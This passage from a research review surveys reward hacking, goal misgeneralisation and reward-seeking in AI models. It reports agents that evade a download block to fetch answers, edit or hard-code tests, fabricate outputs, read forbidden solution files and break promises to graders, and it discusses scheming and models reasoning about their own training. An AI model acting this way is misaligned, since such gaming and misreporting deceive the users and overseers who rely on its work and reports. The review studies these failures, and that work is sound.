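A penalty can also use a different measure of distance. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy. It considers every reward function that has a given correlation r with the proxy over a base policy's behaviour, and trains the new policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these functions scores it lowest.

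If both rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the new policy's average true reward is at least

rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is its average proxy reward. The quantity χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far behaviour has moved from the base policy, and gives great weight to things that the base policy almost never did. Suppose r is 0.6 and P is 2. If χ² is 5, the true reward improves by at least 0.4. If χ² is 8, the bound is −0.4, so the same proxy score no longer guarantees any improvement.

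χ² could be useful against heavy tails because it gives heavy weight to rare behaviour. In the example with errors above a million, the policy's KL divergence is only 0.0003, but its χ² is about 100 million.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a language model and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and tomato watering. It had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and was competitive on true reward. Much of the worst-case advantage is unsurprising, since the method trains for worst-case performance. The traffic and pandemic simulations provide better evidence, because the method also had higher and steadier average scores there over 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at most levels of correlation. On the language model, averaging over several reward models, a common remedy, improved true reward only slightly.

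Nobody has a principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown. The penalty also relies on a neural network's estimate of how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly in the older method, the resulting policies spent much less time on behaviour that the base policy never showed. So some of the earlier exploitation came from a poor estimate of distance, as well as from a poor reward.

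### Coding agents that find the answer

Recent training runs on programming tasks show a more abrupt kind of failure. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen team trained an agent to fix real bugs in open-source software and rewarded it for completing the task. Copies of these projects can contain later versions of the code, including the official fix, so the team removed the usual links to those versions. As training continued, the agent learned to reconnect to GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, and download the fix.

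The agent needed the internet to install packages and read documentation, so the team couldn't disconnect it. They blocked any command that contained both a link to a repository and a keyword such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent what they had blocked. They then plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, over the course of training with and without the block. With the block, scores improved as the agent's average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130, and the team found by inspection that the cheating had been effectively eliminated. The agent trained without it found more and more ways to retrieve the answer.

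Rogero reprints the two curves as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. The agent's behaviour supports this, but the curve from the unblocked run can't show what happened to its real skill, because the score counts a downloaded fix and an original one equally. The block may also miss other routes to the same answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another model, describes an agent that installed a later release of the software it was meant to repair and read the corrected code there. The install command contains neither a repository link nor any of the keywords the Qwen report lists.

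Two smaller experiments did measure real skill separately. In *hacktrace* (2026), the model could see only some of the tests for each programming problem. Seven of ten ordinary training runs ended with programs that passed the visible tests on at least 90 percent of problems but passed all the tests on fewer than 2 percent. When training also penalised shortcuts that a detector flagged, one run passed the visible tests on only 55 percent of problems but passed all the tests on 38 percent. That run produced much better programs despite its lower score, but other runs with the penalty still ended in cheating.

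*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. In an environment that allowed cheating, the model Qwen3-4B ended up cheating 79 percent of the time and scored 11.5 on a set of LeetCode programming problems. Changing how strongly training reinforced suspicious attempts cut the cheating to 18.1 percent and raised the score to 20.1. This suggests that a model rewarded for cheating learns less about programming. But these results are from the end of training, so they don't show whether skill rose before it fell, as in the gold-model curves.

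### The goblins

A proxy can also distort a model's behaviour without any obvious drop in quality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. No evaluation score had fallen sharply enough to alert the company, which investigated because users complained that the model was overfamiliar.

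The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy language. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

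OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model used the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without that personality. The company also found many such mentions in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it describes a feedback loop in which one model's rewarded answers become training data that strengthens the habit.

The repeated rounds that Gao, Schulman and Hilton analysed bring in new judgements that can correct the proxy's mistakes. This loop reuses a model's own answers, so it can preserve those mistakes. A KL penalty might not help, since the next model's starting point may already include the habit.

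OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing its coding agent, Codex, not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt.

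## Do systems trained on a score come to pursue the score?

The Qwen team's agent, which learned to download official bug fixes, may have acquired only a routine for fetching answers. Or it may have been trying to make the tests pass by any available means, in which case it would look for other routes if one were blocked. Its training scores are consistent with both, but the two explanations imply different behaviour once the tests change or are no longer run.

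### Running past the coin

A system can fail to learn the intended goal even when its training rewards exactly that goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it starts at the left of each level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

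Unlike the CoastRunners score, this reward had no loophole. But "get the coin" and "run right" earned the same points in every training level, so the reward did not determine which one the agent learned, and running right seems to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where the agent's abilities carry over to new situations but the goal its designers intended does not.

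The agent's success rate can hide the problem. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that randomly moved or jumped to the right got the coin 55.5 percent of the time. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

Any behaviour fits some utility function, as Shah's twitching robot shows, so Langosco and colleagues needed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a malfunction. They test whether the agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing one of a range of possible goals than if it is following an arbitrary policy with no goal. If so, and the agent earns little reward, they count the failure as goal misgeneralisation.

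Suppose an agent walks ten steps straight to an empty corner of a grid. If reaching that corner is one of 100 equally likely goals, and an agent with that goal would take this exact path one time in ten, then the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing a goal gives the path a probability of at least one in a thousand. A policy that assigned each square one of four directions at random would produce the path about once in a million. The comparison depends on which goals and policies seem plausible beforehand, but inventing a goal afterwards to fit the path doesn't make the goal hypothesis more probable.

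More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level taught the agent to find them anywhere. This worked less well in a maze game, where an agent learned to head for the top right corner instead of the cheese that usually lay there. It kept relying on position until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

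Designers also have to know which two things coincided in training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, because its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. Designers can easily repaint a line or move a coin to separate the two. But reinforcement learning always involves a grader, so "do what the developer wants" and "do what the grader rewards" produce the same behaviour wherever the grader is right.

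### Turner's argument

Turner argued in a 2022 essay that reward doesn't generally become a system's goal. His example is a robot that someone trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. If the robot later works out that each press strengthens its habits, Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, because its training has never strengthened any thoughts about buttons. A robot that cares about tidy rooms even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would retrain the robot to care about pressing.

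Training favours systems that pursue reward, because they get a lot of it, but Turner argues that it also favours systems that pursue anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red things. Similarly, natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but most people care more about food and love than about maximising their number of descendants. The CoinRun agent is a clear small-scale example, since it ended up pursuing neither the coin nor the points.

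Turner defined a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Turner didn't deny that such systems were possible. AIXI, a theoretical agent, is one because it is defined as a maximiser of future reward. Turner expected that systems trained in the usual way might come to value reward somewhat, but not as their main motive.

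This argument depended partly on timing. A network that starts from random parameters has no concept of reward for training to strengthen, and by the time it acquires one it may already pursue other goals. This is true of the CoinRun agent, but a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, and about AI systems that cheat at it, before it receives its first reward.

Turner conceded this point in a December 2025 follow-up and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Training can strengthen thoughts about reward if a model already has them. Turner adds that models may have learned a stereotype that clever AIs crave reward and act it out, and that deliberately making a language model prioritise reward would probably be easy, perhaps just by telling it to.

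### Two things called reward hacking

In the follow-up, Turner also responded to people who thought widespread cheating by language models had refuted the original essay. Turner argued that "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming, as when a model hard-codes the expected outputs of a test, and seeking the reward itself, as when a model overwrites its reward function to return the largest possible number. Turner thinks almost everything researchers have observed is specification gaming, and had argued in the essay only against expecting models to seek reward for its own sake.

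As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, then gave it a chance to alter its own reward function. Turner says it did so 8 times in about 33,000 trials, while Anthropic's own summary gives 45 in 32,768. Both rates are below 0.15 percent. According to the summary, models progressed from flattery to falsifying a checklist and then to changing the reward function, which they had never had a chance to do in training.

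That is some evidence against a strong general drive for reward, though not as much as it seems. The reward function in the experiment always returned −10, so a model that edited it may have been trying to repair something that looked broken, and a model that left it alone may have been cautious about changing other people's code. A model could also choose every action for the sake of its score without ever touching the code that computes it. Turner acknowledges that nobody had tested for this, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

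Turner nevertheless made a prediction that evidence could refute: that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser. The main test would be a published result that met three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, the system prefers more reward without task completion to task completion without more reward over 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks.
- The preference comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations that tell the system to maximise reward.
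- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

To count as spontaneous, the behaviour would also have to come from the training itself and not from the model imitating text about misbehaving AIs. Researchers might show this by reproducing the result in a model that had never been given any text about AI.

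### Motives that score the same

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) compare the possible outcomes of training by treating an AI's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that make some actions more likely than others. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. Training gives more influence to patterns whose actions earn reward, so Mallen and Shlegeris consider which motivations would cause their own influence to grow.

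Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Its actions affect the tests and the reward model, and these determine its reward. The reward determines how much influence the responsible patterns will have once developers deploy the system, and that influence affects what happens in the world afterwards. To assess a motivation, Mallen and Shlegeris work out what it would lead the agent to do in training, then follow this chain to see how much those actions would increase the motivation's influence. Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible:

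- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself, so it does whatever earns the most.
- A schemer wants something that lies beyond deployment, such as long-term power. It earns reward in training because that is how it gets deployed with its aims intact.
- A mixture of narrower motives might include wanting to pass tests, even mistaken ones, and wanting to please the reward model. With the right balance, it earns just as much.

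If the reward is flawed, the motivation developers intended leads to less reward than any of these. For example, if 10 of 100 tests are wrong, an agent that wants to write correct code passes 90, while the other three pass 100. Training can therefore favour any of the three over the intended motivation, but the score gives no basis for choosing among them.

Which of them training produces depends on how likely each was to arise in the first place. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts a prior probability. Suppose the motivations start with the weights below, and each round of training doubles the weight of the three that pass all the tests, relative to the intended one.

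| Motivation | Initial share | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 80% | 11% |
| Mixture of narrower motives | 15% | 67% |
| Reward-seeking | 4% | 18% |
| Scheming | 1% | 4% |

The intended motivation loses most of its share, but reward-seeking remains four times as common as scheming however long training continues. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Mallen and Shlegeris list conflicting considerations. A single goal such as reward applies everywhere, so it may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of habits. It also helps in new training tasks where a system has no suitable habit yet. But habits are quick to apply, and if developers use only a handful of reward functions, a handful of motives may be enough. Schemers might be likely because many different long-term goals lead to scheming, but a schemer that does nothing in training but earn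 reward may gradually lose its ulterior aim and become a reward-seeker.

The distinction matters because the three can behave very differently later. A schemer will probably seek power when it has a safe opportunity. A reward-seeker may act as if it were still in training, in case it is. A mixture could do almost anything, including continuing to behave roughly as it did in training.

Developers can try to tell reward-seekers from schemers with what Mallen and Shlegeris call honest tests, which credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should take the offer, even knowing that developers will then try to remove the tendency. A schemer should decline, to protect its chances of deployment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) warns that if developers keep training until no system takes the offer, they may be left with systems that don't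 believe it, or with "influence-seekers", which want above all to keep their influence over the model's behaviour and will give up reward for it. Redwood Research uses the term fitness-seeker for any system that wants reward or something close to it in the chain that leads to deployment.

An influence-seeker or a schemer has to consider how training will change it, and some models already do. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes an unreleased model that sometimes considered during training how its actions might shape future models. It sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, and sometimes asked for its outputs to be excluded from training. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported related reasoning in the model GLM-5.3 in October 2026. A well-meaning model might also reason this way to avoid reinforcing a bad habit,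 so this isn't evidence of scheming. But it removes one reason to think that current models couldn't scheme.

The behavioural selection model is better at organising hypotheses than at choosing between them. Mallen and Shlegeris admit that their definition of a motivation can describe any behaviour, since "output this action in this context" counts as a motivation. The model's predictions therefore depend entirely on the prior, which Mallen and Shlegeris can describe only loosely. They also say that the model will be of little use if early accidents in training determine which behaviours a system ever tries. The model also doesn't handle systems that reflect on their own values and revise them.

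### How much do prior tendencies matter?

Developers can try to shift the prior by training a good character into a model before rewarding it for anything else. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well such a character survives a reward that opposes it. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

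Without the character training, the share of rewritten requests that received harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 steps. With it, the share was 60 percent at step 60 and about the same as without it by step 120. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following its constitution on other prompts, the share at step 120 was 65 percent. Harmful answers increased about as slowly in a model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular.

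The character training had a clearer effect on how the models explained their answers. The character-trained models argued in 92 percent of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. This looks more like a model that has learned to interpret its rules conveniently than one that has come to pursue reward. The result supports the idea that training works on existing tendencies, but it also shows that good tendencies may not last long.

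Character training made no clear difference when models were rewarded for cheating on programming tasks. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, although they cheated less than the ordinary model on a set of short written tasks unlike those in training.

### Models that reason about graders

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning is about how they will be scored. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this in OpenAI's o3 during a stretch of capabilities training, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the scenario a model has been given. As training went on, metagaming became more common on both capability and alignment tests, and the share of alignment-test transcripts in which the model said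 it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a task where the model's reasoning stayed roughly the same length. Incentives seem to matter more. In one task, the researchers told the model that a high test score would prevent its deployment, and its reasoning about evaluation increased sharply over training. There was no such increase when they told it that a low score would prevent deployment.

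Later alignment training reduced metagaming much more in one task than in another. In a task that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the logs task learned to behave well for better reasons or to leave its reasons unstated.

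Written reasoning is weak evidence of motive. Turner points out that when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X", it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating something it has read about AIs, or pursuing reward only as a means to something else. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tasks, the model reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misbehaviour ended up about where it had started. A better test would change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

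### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project between Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model during training, an evaluation, or a monitor in ordinary use. On this definition, the CoastRunners boat isn't reward-seeking unless it represents whatever awards its points.

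In an example from Højmark and colleagues' shorter account of the work, a user asks one o3 checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains stray data suggesting that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers "4".

Such examples are hard to interpret, because a capable model may treat a grader's preference stated in its prompt as a trick and respond to what it thinks the real evaluator wants. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described a world in which the grader had a particular preference. The documents never showed an AI acting on that preference, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

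An early version of the method failed. When the researchers taught models the preference of only one party, the models tended to infer that other parties shared it. A model that started writing code in the grader's preferred style might have been trying to please the user. So Højmark and colleagues set the grader against someone else. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers a feature f and the user prefers its opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

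grader gap = R(grader wants f, user wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, user wants f),

where R is the rate at which a copy's output has feature f. If the copies show the feature 90 and 20 percent of the time, the gap is 70 percentage points. A model that always sides with the user has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both has a gap of about zero.

Most of the features were coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where a model has little reason of its own to prefer either option. The researchers also replaced the user with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law, and ran comparisons without the grader. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

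On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over training, whoever opposed the grader. The gap between two other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints weren't just better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems and a task about promises, but weaker and less consistent on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely.

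In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't complete its programming task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
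|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the opposite belief, believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. In both conditions, the late checkpoint did what it believed the grader rewarded, keeping its promise when leadership wanted the task done and breaking it when leadership wanted honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, about falsifying regulatory reports.

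### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. The version trained to please the grader, for example, favoured it over the user by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. This is plausible, but it means the method can miss a modest change in which party a model favours unless there is an earlier version to compare with.

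They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average grader gap for one style feature rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, which suggests that the models had picked up a general tendency to satisfy graders as well as specific tricks.

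The evidence for a rise over training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks and without safety training. Fine-tuning on invented documents produces a new model, and the researchers did not check broadly whether it differed from the original in other ways. It clearly had some side effects, since both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking on the early checkpoint well below its usual rate, perhaps because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent. Finding no gap could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't absorb the documents' claims.

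The definition also doesn't fully specify the motive. A reward-seeker and a schemer would both follow the grader while it had power over them, so the gap doesn't distinguish between them. It does help distinguish both from a model that follows its developers' intentions for their own sake, which ordinary training scores can't do.

There is less evidence about released models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that in early tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence in the prompt, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 may have been trying to satisfy whoever was measuring it, or it may have taken the sentence as a hint that cheating was unwelcome. Højmark and colleagues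 avoided prompts because they leave this ambiguity.

### Was Turner wrong?

Turner's central claim, that reward does not become a system's goal by definition, still holds. If it did, the early o3 checkpoint would have cared about its grader as much as the late one, and the CoinRun agent would have gone for the coin. Whether a system comes to pursue its score depends on the system and its training, and can change during a single training run.

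Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a secondary motive looks much weaker. The late checkpoint's honesty depended mainly on what it believed the grader rewarded, at least in the two tasks that tested this. Nobody told it to care about graders or gave it demonstrations of doing so. The result fits the 2022 essay less well than it fits Turner's revised view that training strengthens a concept of reward a language model already has.

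This result doesn't refute the formal prediction, though it comes closer than one might expect. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it gave up on completing the task 91 percent of the time, well above Turner's threshold of 70 percent. But the early checkpoint did so 76 percent of the time, despite being much less sensitive to the grader, so much of this behaviour probably reflects the documents' emphasis on honesty. Two honesty tasks also aren't a varied set. Most importantly, the model did what it thought the grader would reward and did not try to tamper with the reward.

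That last condition makes the prediction harder to refute, but also less relevant to whether developers can rely on a model. A model that keeps promises only when it thinks a grader rewards doing so is a problem even if it never touches its reward function, because its good behaviour in tests may not continue elsewhere. These checkpoints' readiness to follow the grader varied from task to task, so they are not the single-minded maximisers that Russell warned about. Reward-seeking looks like one of several strong motives in them, and training on graded tasks can strengthen it.

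A more direct test of Turner's first condition would use a choice that doesn't involve honesty. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that its grader rewards leaving a harmless task unfinished and another that the grader rewards finishing it, then see whether the first copy leaves the task unfinished.

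## How often do current models meet the letter of a task and miss its purpose?

Researchers can count how often a model earns a good score in a way its user would reject, whatever the model's motive. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, language models can usually identify what their designers want, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that they still sometimes earn scores in this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, kept finding impossibly high scores in its own tests.

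### Cheating that the model knows is unwanted

In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code computed the correct answer first, so o3 wrote a program that found this answer in the scorer's memory and returned it. The program also switched off a step needed for accurate timing, which made it appear to run almost instantly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

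METR also tried asking for honest work. It added one of four instructions to a task about making a training script run faster, ran o3 20 times with each, and counted how often the first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero reprints the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to use only the approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
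| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to "reward hack" | 70% |
| A statement that the work will help fight Alzheimer's disease, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

o3 planned to cheat in most runs whatever it was told. A difference of ten percentage points is only two runs out of 20, so these figures don't show that any of the instructions helped or that asking for intended methods backfired. METR knew of only one comparable case of cheating among its human testers, who earned more for higher scores, though they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

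The 80 percent figure comes from a single task. Across HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 percent. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function, or because the tasks were harder.

### Gaming outside programming

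In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a customer service agent has to send every customer a link to rate its performance. The researchers measured how much more often the agent left out the link when the customer was angry. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, an email assistant has to sort messages, one of which recommends replacing the assistant.

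Every model gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Even so, when Sonnet 3.7 was asked to summarise several articles and found one file empty, it read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary.

The researchers then compared four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to improve step-by-step work on problems such as maths and coding. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, it roughly quadrupled in the coding settings but rose by only 43 percent elsewhere. Some of this increase reflects ability, because before this training the models often couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. But ability can't explain a rise in the multiple-choice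 settings, where cheating only requires picking an option.

Letting models reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning, so longer reasoning doesn't simply give a model more time to think of exploits.

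### When honest work takes longer

Models may also cheat more as the honest route gets longer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. In one task, the agent has to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 noticed a file of precomputed answers, which the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied them in two steps. In another task, the agent has to train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, invented plausible figures and submitted an empty file as the model.

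Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The typical honest solution grew from 12 steps to 23. None of the 13 models cheated less on the harder versions.

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
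| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own, but the pattern across all 13 models is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who saw 0 percent on the standard tasks would therefore have had little reason to expect 0 percent on harder work.

Cheating also jumped when an agent had to complete five tasks in a row instead of four. The fifth task is the first whose result the agent can't check, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman argues that shortcuts become more attractive when careful work no longer gives the agent any assurance of success.

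Cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent when Thaman changed the environment by removing access to files the agents didn't need, protecting the grading code and verifying each step. Models still completed almost as many tasks correctly (82.8 percent, compared with 83.2 percent before). These precautions cover the exploits that Thaman knew about, and a more capable model might find others.

### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

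In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took ordinary programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, if the instructions say a function should return 2 for a certain input, the test might require 3. A program can pass only by breaking the rules, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of these tasks when they came from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, but on only 2.9 percent when they came from LiveCodeBench, which uses short self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests despite explicit instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the test inputs, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

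Instructions had far more effect here than in METR's experiment. On one set of LiveCodeBench problems, switching from a loose prompt to a strict one cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent and o3's from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The strict prompt told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, whereas METR's additions asked o3 to behave well without offering another way to finish. On the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a person, and GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that giving models another way to end a task greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's models and Grok, but not by the others.

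In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) found that specific prohibitions also work better than general ones with newer models. They left the solution and tests for each of 89 command-line tasks in a folder the agent could open, and used software to record any access. GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5 percent of tasks with no warning, in 15.9 percent with a vague warning against exploiting vulnerabilities, and in none when told not to open solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 47.7 percent of tasks with no warning, in 59.8 percent with the vague warning, and in 16.3 percent even when the prompt forbade it to read that folder.

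A model can also read a prohibition literally and miss its purpose. GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in the forbidden folder and then reasoned, "The instruction says don't read content, not don't run." Developers can forbid only the exploits they have thought of, so Roth and colleagues regard the vague warning as the most realistic condition.

### Passing the tests without building the product

A program can also pass its tests but miss the purpose of the task without any obvious cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features, as real use would, without adding any requirements. They call the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests the reward hacking gap.

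In the most extreme case, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the results of the visible test programs, then stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure running the agent discarded that compiler because the lookup table scored higher.

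Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its grouping function couldn't handle columns that came from joining two tables. The database failed to meet the purpose of the task, but that may just be bad engineering. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap for the database task from 35 to 9 percentage points. Doing the same for the compiler widened the gap by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy so many tests at once.

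Gaps were larger for bigger projects. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although project size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues argue that the number of ways features interact grows much faster than the number of tests.

### Do more capable models game more?

On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. On SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps. The results differ partly because incompetence lowers the measured cheating rate on ImpossibleBench but widens the gap on SpecBench. ImpossibleBench counts only a pass as cheating, so a model that tries to cheat and fails is counted as honest. On SpecBench, a model that tries to write a good database and fails is counted as having gamed the tests.

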